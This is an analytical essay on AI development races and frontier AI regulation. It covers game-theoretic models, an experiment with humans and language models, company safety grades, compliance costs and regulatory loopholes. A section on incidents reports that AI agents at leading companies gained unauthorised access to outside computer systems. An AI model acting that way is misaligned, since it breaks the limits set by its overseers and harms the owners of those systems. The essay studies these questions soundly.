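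The possible gain from slowing is therefore about five times the possible loss, so a leader choosing between these two plans should slow down if it sees at least a 17% chance that the follower will settle. Both developers could accept a common rule fairly easily here, since it would give them the outcome they prefer and they would need only an assurance that it applied to both. At an effective hazard below 0.5, each would look for a way around the rule.

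A voluntary slowdown also has a better chance if it begins early. A leader whose model is already far above the threshold would have to wait a long time for safety to catch up, losing growth and risking disaster throughout, so it prefers to keep racing.

Regulating only the leader could make a safe pace of development harder to sustain. In one version of the model, both developers keep to the safe pace because each expects the other to race if it breaks away. A law that holds one developer to that pace prevents it from racing in response, so the other no longer faces that threat.

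Suppose the follower has drawn level, the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, and the other numbers are unchanged. The follower would earn 0.417 by racing past a rival that must stay at the safe pace and 0.400 by staying alongside. If the hazard instead builds up gradually, as in Fudenberg and Koh's example, the two payoffs are almost equal. A rule that restrains only the leader can therefore let an unrestrained developer take the lead.

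### Restraint that rivals cannot see

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a case in which rivals see a developer's internal model only when it is deployed, after a time L. A developer that secretly abandons the safe pace builds up a lead of (1 − g)L before rivals can respond. If the safe pace is half of full speed (g = 0.5) and models stay hidden for six months, the lead equals three months of full-speed work. A rival can then race too, but it can't close the gap because both are now at full speed.

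When the hazard is high, pacing holds regardless of the delay. When the hazard is moderate, pacing holds only if the delay is short enough, and when it is low, pacing fails even with a tiny delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside companies to shorten the delay.

In their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider developers that can stop but never restart. They show that if everyone immediately sees when a developer stops, two rational developers will both stop by the time risk reaches a certain level, because each knows that when it stops, the other will prefer to stop too. They note that the argument extends to more than two developers, since each stop leaves one fewer until the last has nobody to race.

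When developers are slow to find out that a rival has stopped, the race can sustain itself forever, which makes disaster certain. A developer that stops loses ground long before its rival knows. If detection is faster but imperfect, developers are instead tempted to wait for proof that their rival has stopped before they stop themselves.

Fudenberg and Koh also study what happens when a developer suspects that its rival will never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. A rule that leaves out a serious competitor could create this distrust, because the covered developers would know that nothing requires that competitor to stop.

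This argument for openness seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's skill. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that developers compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut corners to win when they learn they are close. A regulator could avoid much of the problem if it confirmed that each developer was keeping to the limit but kept the capabilities of that developer's models secret from rivals.

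Companies would find it hard to arrange a joint limit themselves. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a developer that decides on its own to pause would face little difficulty under American antitrust law, but a coordinated pause may be unlawful.

### A rival abroad

A national law can bind every frontier developer at home and still miss one in another country. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the same scenario to a leading country and a follower six months behind. In the main example, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Once the leader has stopped, those ideas run out as the follower closes the gap, so catching up takes 12 months.

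The leading country has some room to act alone. If it pauses for 12 months while the follower races, the combined risk of catastrophe falls from 80% to 29%. If both countries pause, the risk falls to 27%, so the follower's participation makes little difference in the first year. After that, a leader that is still paused alone loses its lead. A joint pause can continue, and at 24 months it reduces the risk to 7%.

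These figures are based on the assumption that the danger ends everywhere once either country reaches the highest level of capability, perhaps because its AI can defend against the other's. If each country's danger instead continues until its own development is complete, the 24-month joint pause leaves the risk at 79%. Almost all the benefit of the longer pause therefore depends on this assumption, which nobody can test yet.

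The foreign rival also limits how strict a domestic rule can be. Gan calculates that the leading country must spend about 0.86% of its computing power on capability research to be sure of staying ahead. The common rule that reduced domestic risk to 6% allows only 0.06%. The country would lose its lead if the government kept that rule for 69 months, unless foreign developers were under a similar limit.

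Some domestic rules even raise the combined risk. For example, a monthly ceiling on risk makes the leader safer but slows it most when its models are already very capable. The follower then catches up at that dangerous stage, while learning about safety half as fast as the leader.

### Why small developers are different

These models support regulating every developer that could finish first or catch up with the leader. They give little reason to regulate the hundreds of others, which create almost none of the pressure to race.

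In Armstrong and colleagues' model, abandoning every precaution adds only one point to a team's score, so a team more than a point behind a completely safe leader can't win, however reckless it is. Gan's formula for awarding the prize gives a developer four years behind three tied leaders less than a 1% chance of winning, so that developer's presence hardly changes what the leaders gain by hurrying. The increase in risk that Gan finds between two developers and five comes from adding developers who are level with the others.

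Small developers also add little risk in these models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, risk depends only on the most capable model, so a follower can go at full speed without adding risk until it catches up. Gan's international model sets the follower's risk at zero until its AI can automate the engineering work of building AI. Limiting the speed of developers below that level would cost them money and give the regulator more companies to watch without reducing risk.

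The models don't cover people who misuse weaker systems, for example to commit fraud. A government may have good reasons to regulate such misuse, but those reasons don't depend on who is winning the race.

A follower needs to come under the limit by the time it reaches the frontier. Otherwise the rule would slow the current leader and leave a developer that catches up free to race ahead. Setting a coverage test in advance that applies to any developer reaching the frontier would prevent this.

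## Who cuts corners more, the leaders or the followers?

Whether the leader or a follower takes more risk depends on the size of the gap between them, how much each minds losing, and what each knows about the other. A leader that is well ahead can spend a few extra months on testing and still finish first. But the leader also has the most to lose if somebody overtakes it, so a close rival may push it into skipping tests. A follower benefits from cutting corners only if it is near enough for the extra speed to matter.

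### When a follower gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states racing to use a powerful and dangerous technology. Each starts with some knowledge of the technology and may learn more over time. In every period, a state can wait, use the most powerful version it knows how to build, or use a weaker version that it understands better. The most powerful version is the most likely to win the race and to cause a disaster that harms both states. A state that has fully mastered the technology can use it without risk.

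Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −1. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, e is enmity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how much a competitor minds losing.

In a simplified example, a follower deciding whether to gamble will certainly lose if it waits. If it uses its best version now, it has a 20% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and a 70% chance of losing without causing one.

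| Follower's situation | Payoff from gambling | Payoff from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (0.8) | −0.66 | −0.80 | Gamble |
| Low enmity (0.3) | −0.31 | −0.30 | Wait |
| High enmity (0.8), but only a 2% chance of winning | −0.804 | −0.800 | Wait |

The follower gambles when e × q is greater than the chance of disaster, where q is the chance that its attempt ends the race by either winning or causing a disaster. So a follower is dangerous when it badly wants to win and is close enough to have a real chance. A follower that is far behind has little reason to take the risk.

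In the full model, a follower can also wait in the hope of catching up. Stafford and colleagues show that, for a range of risks and learning speeds, the size of e × q determines whether a gap or a tie is more dangerous. When e × q is very low, both states wait until the technology is safe. When it is moderate, the follower waits until it catches up, and then both take some risk, so a tie is more dangerous. When it is high, the follower gambles on technology it barely understands. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, so closing the gap would lower the risk.

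A follower that gambles can also make the leader less careful, because the leader may rush to win before the follower causes a disaster that would hit them both. The results are similar with three states, except that at intermediate values two leaders and one follower can be safer than a three-way tie or a single leader.

Small improvements in safety can increase the overall risk in this model. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, the follower holds back when its most powerful version has an 18% chance of causing a disaster. If safety research lowers that chance to 16%, both states use their most powerful versions, and the overall risk rises. Larger improvements reduce the overall risk. A leader that gives its followers slightly better safety tools could therefore lead them to use more powerful versions.

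The model describes states, and companies may have different values of e. A follower with a profitable business elsewhere can survive losing an AI race, so it has less reason to take risks. For a start-up, losing may mean bankruptcy. Since a company can lose no more than it has, a disaster might cost the start-up little more than losing the race would. Its e would then be close to 1, even if the public would much rather it lost than caused a disaster. On this reasoning, the followers to watch are those that are close to the frontier and have no other source of income.

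### What each side knows about the gap

The follower in that calculation knows how far behind it is. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) examines what happens when the follower doesn't know this. The paper extends Armstrong and colleagues' race, in which a team's score is its capability minus its safety. In the extended version, a higher score improves a state's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee a win.

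Take first the extreme case in which both sides know the gap and the higher score always wins. The leader's level of safety is then the gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, and the follower's is 1 − e times the leader's. With an enmity of 0.9, that gives:

| Leader's advantage in capability | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.025 | 75% |
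| 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 50% |
| 0.9 or more | 1 | 0.1 | 0% |

The follower is far more reckless than the leader unless the two are level. But any disaster comes from the leader's technology, because the leader gives up just enough safety to stay ahead, wins, and uses what it has built. An inspector who visited only the leader would find the dangerous technology but not the cause of the danger, which is the follower's willingness to cut corners.

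If each side knows only its own capability, the danger comes mostly from weak competitors that take a large risk and happen to win, as in Armstrong and colleagues' version. Openness about capabilities leads rivals to take less risk when they are far apart and more when they are close, so its overall effect depends on how much a small lead raises the chance of winning. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, openness is safer as long as a lead of a tenth of a point gives less than about a 65% chance of winning. Above that, secrecy is safer. They conclude that openness helps early in a technology's development, when luck matters more, and can do harm near the end.

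A competitor can also be wrong about whether it is ahead. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case to illustrate their model, not to test it, but it shows that a leader that thinks it is behind can act like a desperate follower. An AI company that overestimates a rival's unreleased model might do the same.

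The analysis so far assumes that only the winner's technology can cause harm. If the loser's can too, both sides become less careful, because each gets less of the benefit of its own caution. When nobody knows how capable anyone is, enmity is 0.9, and winner and loser affect the risk equally, each side chooses up to 45% less safety than it would if only the winner affected the risk. Real AI developers are closer to the case where the loser can also cause harm, because those in second or fifth place also release their models.

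### People and language models in the same race

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han also offers evidence on whether people take more risks when they are behind. In each round, a player who chose UNSAFE earned 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while a player who chose SAFE earned 1 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, but could then lose everything. The chance of that loss was the group's maximum (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played UNSAFE. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had played UNSAFE in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

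Fernández Domingos and Han planned two tests, and neither found a significant effect. One compared the 60% and 90% groups. The other examined whether people's taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, predicted unsafe play. They added the 10% group later. Its members probably played UNSAFE more often than the others, although they write the opposite in one caption.

In their unplanned analysis of 2,888 decisions, position had a weaker effect than a rival's unsafe move, and the effect of position depended on what had happened in the previous round. The table shows what their most detailed estimates imply.

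| Previous round | Change in the odds of playing UNSAFE for each step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both played SAFE | −26% |
| Only the rival played UNSAFE | −8% |
| Only the participant played UNSAFE | +19% |
| Both played UNSAFE | +23% |

People who were behind were more likely to turn unsafe after a round in which both players had been safe, while people in front were more likely to continue after an unsafe move of their own. The first result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out what each person did in the first round (p = 0.11). A simpler analysis, which assumed that position had the same effect whatever the previous moves, suggested slightly more unsafe play by those in front, but the difference was not significant. The paper's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, claims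 more than these results support.

The rules of the game also encouraged people who were behind to play UNSAFE. Only someone who won or tied could suffer the loss, so a participant who was sure to lose earned more each round by playing UNSAFE, without risk. In a real race, a follower that causes an accident faces the consequences even if it is in second place.

The winners played UNSAFE more often than the losers, by 16 percentage points in a reanalysis by Pham and colleagues. This is partly because each unsafe move carried a player half a step further than a safe one. Similarly, a developer may be ahead because it skipped precautions earlier, so comparing leaders' and followers' safety records can't show how being ahead or behind changes a developer's behaviour.

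In August 2026, Pham and colleagues had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds of two-player races, people played UNSAFE 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for three Gemini models. These rates measure how each model plays one game under one set of instructions, not how carefully Anthropic, OpenAI or Google develops its products.

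Position had no consistent effect in races with three to five models. GPT-5-nano played UNSAFE 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% when it was last, which fits the idea that followers gamble. But when the instructions described the company's executive as strongly risk-seeking, leaders played UNSAFE 63% of the time and those in last place 50%. Pham and colleagues suggest that models that had already played UNSAFE often were more likely to be in front. Without such a description, GPT-5.4-nano played UNSAFE about 85% of the time in every position.

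The description of the executive mattered far more than rank. Moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-seeking one raised unsafe play by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The models also had trouble keeping track of the race, which limits these results. In a separate test, a small Qwen model answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of those about how a move changed the state of play.

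### Safety grades for real companies

Evidence about real developers comes mainly from what they publish. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades nine companies. The institute is an American think tank that campaigns on the dangers of AI, and it funded Han's research on safety in AI races. Seven researchers and governance experts graded each company on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

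| Rank | Company | Grade | Score | Answered the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| 2 | OpenAI | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| 4 | Meta | Between C and F | 0.65 to 2.01 | Yes |
| 5 | Z.ai | Between C and F | 0.65 to 2.01 | Yes |
| 6 | Alibaba Cloud | Between C and F | 0.65 to 2.01 | No |
| 7 | xAI | F | 0.65 | No |
| 8 | DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | No |
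| 9 | Mistral | F | Below 0.47 | No |

The scores come from eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The survey responses come from NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

Judging by the grades alone, followers seem more careless. The three companies with the highest grades also build some of the most capable models in the world, and the three that failed have less capable ones. The failing companies are from the United States, China and France, so the pattern isn't simply a difference between American and Chinese companies.

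But the last column suggests another explanation, because the four companies that did not answer the survey are also the four with the lowest grades. The reviewers relied on public documents and on what companies told them, so a company that runs careful tests but doesn't disclose them gets a low grade, while one that publishes an excellent policy and ignores it may get a high one. Laws that make the largest developers publish safety plans also give reviewers more to credit them for. As eWeek points out, the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

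Silence may still be informative, because a company with good safety practices has an obvious reason to describe them, especially when the alternative is an F. Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index doesn't suit its way of developing AI, which is to release models that anyone can download and change. Some safeguards, such as cutting off an abusive customer, do depend on running the model as a service. But a company can test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it in either form, and testing matters more when nobody can recall the model afterwards.

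The order of the followers also changes quickly. In the previous edition, which Fortune (2025) covered in December, xAI came fourth and Meta sixth. Seven months later, Meta was fourth and xAI seventh, while the top three had not moved. If a regulator used the latest grades to choose which followers to inspect, the grades might be out of date by the time inspections began.

The grades also don't show that the leaders are safe, since leaders may be more careful than followers and still not careful enough for the models they build. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. None of the nine companies got an A in any category, and the reviewers called the whole industry's efforts against existential threats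 "entirely inadequate".

A lead does sometimes allow a developer to be more cautious. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its most powerful model, Mythos, only to a handful of trusted organisations, because the model could expose security flaws to attackers. NDTV reports the decision but not what it cost the company. The same restraint would probably have cost a developer more if a rival were already selling an equally capable model.

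### Incidents at the leading companies

In 2026, AI agents run by leading companies gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have the highest grades in the index, both disclosed such incidents. The incidents are direct evidence of poor containment at companies with relatively good safety reputations, and an index based largely on policies and company statements could not have predicted them.

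These incidents are weaker evidence that leaders are more careless than followers. Leading companies build agents that are better at breaking into computers, and they test them on that skill. A less capable agent might fail to escape from a badly designed test, so its developer would have nothing to report despite being just as careless.

Leaders are more likely to notice an incident and publish it, because they have more staff to read the records of what their agents did, and journalists, customers and governments watch them closely. Suppose a leader and a follower each have ten incidents in a year. If the leader detects and publishes eight, while the follower detects one and keeps it private, the public record will show eight incidents for the leader and none for the follower. A regulator that targeted companies by the number of incidents they disclosed would punish the leader for monitoring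 its agents and give every developer a reason to monitor less.

A fair comparison would need the number of incidents per hour of agent work on similar tasks, with outsiders checking every company's records in the same way. Without that, the incidents show that leaders need supervision but provide very little evidence about whether followers need less.

### How soon followers catch up

A follower's carelessness matters most once its models can do what made the leader's models dangerous. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. It had estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download, lagged by about three months on average. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimated in December 2025 that open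 models lagged by four to eight months. These estimates compare different models over different periods, and all predate the models released in the summer of 2026, so the gap may now be wider or narrower.

Test scores may also understate the gap, because a developer can train a model to do well on popular tests without matching a leader's model at unfamiliar work. Even so, a lag of several months gives regulators little time, because a legislature often needs a year or more to pass a law.

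Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader's model gains a dangerous ability and its safeguards keep the chance of serious misuse to 0.1% a month. Seven months later, a follower releases an equally capable model with much weaker safeguards, and the chance is 1% a month. By then, the leader's model has created a total risk of about 0.7%. The follower's model passes that total in less than a month. Whenever one developer is much more careless than another, a head start of a few months makes little difference to which of them creates more risk in total.

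As in Gan's model, a follower could be safer than the leader was at the same stage if it adopts safety research published since then. The failing grades are some reason to doubt that every follower does. By then, the leader has usually moved on to a more capable model with dangers that nobody has studied yet. Once a follower reaches the leader's old position, the follower's conduct matters too, but the leader's remains just as important.

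## How do targeted and broad rules affect competition?

A rule that reaches followers before they catch up has to cover some smaller companies, which find compliance harder to afford. Much of the work, such as writing a safety plan, documenting tests and reporting accidents, costs about the same whatever a developer earns. Suppose it costs every covered developer $10 million a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, 2% for one earning $500 million and 50% for a start-up earning $20 million.

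A broad rule that cost each developer $10 million would protect the largest companies from competition by driving out small rivals and discouraging new ones. A targeted rule that applies only to developers with at least $500 million in sales would spare start-ups, but it would give developers just below the threshold a cost advantage over those just above it, and a reason not to grow past it. If each extra dollar of sales brings 20 cents of profit, a developer that crosses the threshold needs another $50 million in sales to cover $10 million in compliance costs. A developer that expects sales between $500 million and $550 million would make more profit by staying just below $500 million.

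Fast growth weakens this incentive. A company whose revenue doubles every year grows from $500 million to $550 million in about seven weeks, so it is unlikely to turn customers away to avoid the rule. A compute threshold is easier to stay below, because a developer decides how much computing power to use for each model and may be able to make up for a smaller training run in other ways.

### Why small firms often get lighter rules

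*The Economics of Regulatory Tiering* (Brock and Evans, 1985) examines when it makes sense to regulate small firms more lightly. In its model, firms harm other people, and the regulator taxes the harm to reduce it. Collecting the tax costs both the firm and the regulator money. When compliance costs large firms less relative to their size, lighter rules for small firms can sometimes leave some people better off and nobody worse off.

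Suppose a pollution inspection costs $50,000. It is worth doing at a large factory where it prevents $1 million of damage, but at a small workshop where it prevents $10,000 of damage, it costs $40,000 more than it saves.

The example works because smaller firms do less damage. AI developers don't always fit this pattern, since a laboratory with no customers can train a frontier model. The argument therefore supports exempting developers whose models can do little damage, but not exempting a small company with a dangerous model.

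### What compliance costs

The $10 million figure is invented, and published estimates for frontier developers are mostly much lower. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed one. It assumes that a developer needs five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months to test each model, plus an outside evaluation, technical documents and a quality management system.

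| Operations used to train the model | Total investment in the model | Compliance cost | Compliance as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| 10^26 | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Computing power rises a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom, but compliance costs rise by only about 70%. The percentage burden is therefore about 19 times as high for the smallest of these models as for the largest.

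The Future Society wanted stricter rules and published these figures while the EU was still negotiating the Act. It based them on a draft article from the European Parliament, not the final law. It also assumed that developers buy their chips, which raises the total investment and makes compliance costs look small by comparison. Renting enough computing power for a run of 10^25 operations costs about $14 million by the earlier calculation, and €1 million is about 8% of that. The estimate also leaves out the safety testing that leading companies already do, which a newcomer might have to set up from scratch.

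*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher estimate, from a 2021 study by Laurer and others, that complying with the EU AI Act could account for up to 17% of an AI system's total cost. It also cites an estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system. These figures concern individual AI systems, not frontier models, and the 17% estimate dates from three years before the Act became law. Spending €400,000 on compliance is a heavy burden for a product that costs €2 million to build, but it would be less than 1% of the investment in even the smallest model in the table. The paper uses the figures to argue for automating compliance, and that argument is stronger if compliance is expensive.

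For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, asked several chatbots how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 a year after that. At $100 an hour, the highest first-year estimate comes to $281,000, or 0.06% of revenue for a company earning $500 million. Rinehart opposed the bill. The estimates are based on the bill's text before it was amended, and they leave out the computing power needed for tests.

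*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the Commerce Department expected a federal reporting rule it proposed in 2024 to take 5,000 hours a year across no more than 15 companies, or 333 hours each if all 15 were covered. Three industry groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that this was far too low. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at between $570,000 and $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart also uses chatbots' estimates to argue that official ones are too low, but one of the three chatbots he asked about this rule gave 280 hours, below the official figure.

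A limited search found no estimate of compliance costs for California's SB 53. The law's transparency duties probably cost less than the testing that The Future Society priced. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, judged that big companies could mostly manage even the EU draft's heaviest duties.

None of these estimates includes the cost of waiting. If a new model would bring in $1 billion a year, delaying its release by three months costs about $250 million in sales, far more than the paperwork. Lost sales grow with the size of the business, so they don't favour large companies the way fixed costs do. But a large company can rely on income from its other products while it waits, and a start-up may run out of money.

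### What happened in other industries

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a broad rule that covers companies of every size. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) studied its effect on competition by following more than 27,000 popular websites through 2018. The researchers' software visited each site as if from France and recorded which outside companies supplied its advertising, video, visitor statistics and other services.

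One week after enforcement began in May 2018, the websites were using 15% fewer suppliers. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, especially Google and Facebook, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. By the end of the year, both changes had disappeared overall. In advertising, the area that regulators watched most closely, concentration rose by 25% at first and was still 6% higher at the end of the year.

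Johnson and colleagues trust the short-term results more, because websites had been adding suppliers for years and there was no clean comparison group. They also didn't observe prices, so they can't tell whether the larger suppliers used their position to charge more. *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data*, by Batikas, Bechtold and colleagues, supports the main finding. It tracked more than 110,000 websites for 18 months and found that concentration rose and most suppliers lost market share.

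In these studies, concentration rose because customers switched suppliers. A website that shared data with an obscure supplier risked a fine, and a well-known supplier may have looked safer. Even a targeted AI rule could have a similar effect if, for example, a hospital preferred a model whose developer has to publish a safety plan over one from an exempt start-up. But the effect should be weaker than under the GDPR, because laws such as SB 53 put the duties on developers and don't fine their customers.

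A size threshold can lead firms to stay just below it, as French labour law shows. A firm with 50 or more workers has to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) found a cluster of French firms just below 50 workers and a sharp drop at 50, using data from 1995 to 2007. The United States has no such cluster. They compared the French pattern with the smooth distribution they would expect without the law, and estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

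In their model, the French economy loses 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages can fall freely. Small firms below the threshold gained because they avoided the extra duties and could hire at lower wages, since larger firms were hiring less. If a rule led frontier developers to buy fewer chips or hire fewer researchers, exempt developers might benefit in the same way.

The size of the French losses doesn't apply to AI, because the labour law affected much of the economy and its cost rose with every worker. AI developers may cluster below a threshold as French firms did, but to a lesser extent. A French firm can stay at 49 workers for decades and remain in business, while a developer that refuses to train larger models may fall behind its competitors. Staying below a threshold therefore makes most sense for developers that aren't trying to reach the frontier, and for them the loss of safety is usually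 small.

American air-quality rules are a more worrying comparison. Since 1978, the government has decided each year which counties meet its air standards. Plants in counties that fail need special equipment, and the rules and their enforcement are stricter for large plants. In *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries*, Becker and Henderson (2000) found that these rules reduced the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26% to 45% in the counties that failed. The effects were largest in industries with big plants, and production moved towards single-plant firms, which faced less regulation. Becker and Henderson conclude that the shift to small plants made pollution worse, as did exempting older plants from some requirements.

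The 26% to 45% figure is a difference between places, so it includes plants that opened in cleaner counties instead. For AI, the shift to less regulated producers matters more than the exact number. A small factory can make the same chemical as a large one, but a small developer usually can't build a frontier model from scratch. If building one became cheap, a rule for large developers could move dangerous work to companies that nobody inspects.

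The exemption for older plants would probably matter less in AI, where a model can be out of date within a year. The EU AI Act gave models already on the market in August 2025 two more years to comply, and developers will have replaced many of them by then. Models with published weights are an exception, because people can keep using them.

Permits also changed how companies invested. In a 1997 version of the study, Becker and Henderson found that new plants in the failing counties started out 50% to 100% larger than new plants elsewhere, apparently because companies invested more up front when they had to negotiate a permit. The difference disappeared among plants more than ten years old. If every new AI model needed an expensive approval, developers might likewise release fewer models, with bigger jumps in ability between them. Regulators would then have fewer chances to learn from one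 model before the next came out.

### Ways around a coverage test

Companies have often redesigned products to escape rules. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, some seed producers used radiation and chemicals to produce plants with similar qualities that the law didn't count as genetically modified. It also describes a car that Chrysler designed to count as a light truck, because trucks faced looser environmental rules.

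For AI, claims that developers will change their behaviour to avoid regulation are mostly predictions. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of such avoidance under the EU AI Act by June 2025, when many of its duties did not yet apply. A limited search found no confirmed case of a developer limiting a model's training, splitting itself up or moving its laboratory to escape a law on frontier AI. Companies rarely advertise such decisions, so this is weak evidence that none has made them.

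DeepSeek trained R1 below the thresholds, but the company had other reasons to use less computing power, including American limits on chip exports. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, lists several ways to turn a large model into a smaller one that keeps much of its ability, such as distillation and removing parts that contribute little. The rules still cover a developer that trains the large model itself, but they may not cover one that distils somebody else's.

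A developer could also try to undercount the computing power it uses. Toner and Fist, who summarised a series of expert workshops in 2023, predicted this kind of creative accounting. They compared it to American bank customers splitting large payments into smaller ones because banks must report transactions above $10,000. A developer might describe one long training run as several separate projects. California makes this harder by also counting the computing power used for later fine-tuning.

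A developer can't avoid SB 53's heavier duties by moving sales to a subsidiary, because the law counts affiliates' revenue. But an independent partner would not normally be an affiliate, so a laboratory with no other income might avoid those duties by training a model and licensing it for a modest fee to an unrelated company that sells it. New York's original bill addressed one version of this arrangement by also covering anyone who bought the full rights to an expensive model. No frontier developer is known to have divided the work this way.

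Building on another developer's model is well documented because thousands of start-ups do it, usually to save money and not to avoid regulation. It need not reduce safety if the original developer has tested the model and the start-up changes little. But rules for large developers can still burden the companies they exempt. A letter in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates* warned that delays to large models would slow the start-ups that build on them. This is a prediction by opponents of the New York bill, and it applies more to rules that delay releases than to rules that require a published plan.

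The AI Alliance, an industry group that IBM and Meta launched, predicted that companies might move research out of New York or stop working with its universities. Moving a laboratory does little to avoid a law that also covers models sold in the state from elsewhere. The EU AI Act works this way, so a developer would have to give up European customers to escape it. The air-quality rules were easier to avoid because they depended on a plant's location, regardless of where its products went.

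Some companies do withhold products from a market. In July 2024, Meta announced that it would not release an image-capable version of its Llama model in the EU, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The dispute was mainly about data protection, so it doesn't show that the AI Act causes companies to withhold products. Small markets are the easiest to leave. Johnson and colleagues found that websites with few European visitors dropped more suppliers than those with many, perhaps because GDPR fines depend on worldwide revenue.

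A covered developer can also break the rule. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 gives a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. If compliance really cost $10 million a year, a company that cared only about money might accept a few fines. Many websites similarly broke the GDPR by loading tracking files before visitors had agreed to them. French regulators did not issue the first fines for this until the end of 2020.

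### Do frontier rules protect the leaders?

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI soon supported him. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites the critics Doctorow and Horowitz, who warned that year that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. They had some reason to be suspicious, since a company that asks the government to restrain its whole industry may expect the restraint to hurt its rivals more than itself.

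The usual reply is that high thresholds leave small firms alone. Toner and Fist note that a threshold set at training runs costing tens or hundreds of millions of dollars automatically exempts smaller developers. In *RTFB*, the commentator Zvi (thezvi) made the same case for New York's original bill. He argued that the "smaller" companies it would burden were a handful of large ones, that compliance would be a tiny part of their costs, and that nobody else would be affected.

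This reply is convincing for laws with a high revenue threshold. It is weaker for thresholds based only on computing power, which is why Sacks objected to one set at 10^25 operations. According to interface, a think tank, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice was meant to cover only 5 to 15 companies, although more than 30 models had already passed the AI Act's threshold. Maldonado uses the term "compliance tax" for the cost to developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk.

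Exempting small firms also doesn't fully answer the charge that regulation protects the leaders, because a start-up can challenge them only by growing until the rule covers it. By then the leaders may have had the required staff and procedures for years. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York bill, said it would require few changes from most AI companies. The law therefore adds little cost for companies already doing the work, but a newcomer has to pay for all of it. On the estimates above, that would be perhaps a million dollars or two per model, which is small next to the cost of training one, so disclosure laws of this kind offer the leaders little protection.

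A limit on the speed of development could protect leading developers much more, depending on its form. Suppose the leader's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and a challenger's scores 80. If a rule lets each company improve by up to 10% a year, the leader stays 25% ahead as long as both improve at that rate. If the rule sets a ceiling of 110 for everyone, the challenger can catch up. A ceiling that rises with safety research, like the safe pace in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, restrains the leader first, which helps its rivals. But it also brings more developers level with the leader, which makes the race more dangerous if the ceiling fails.

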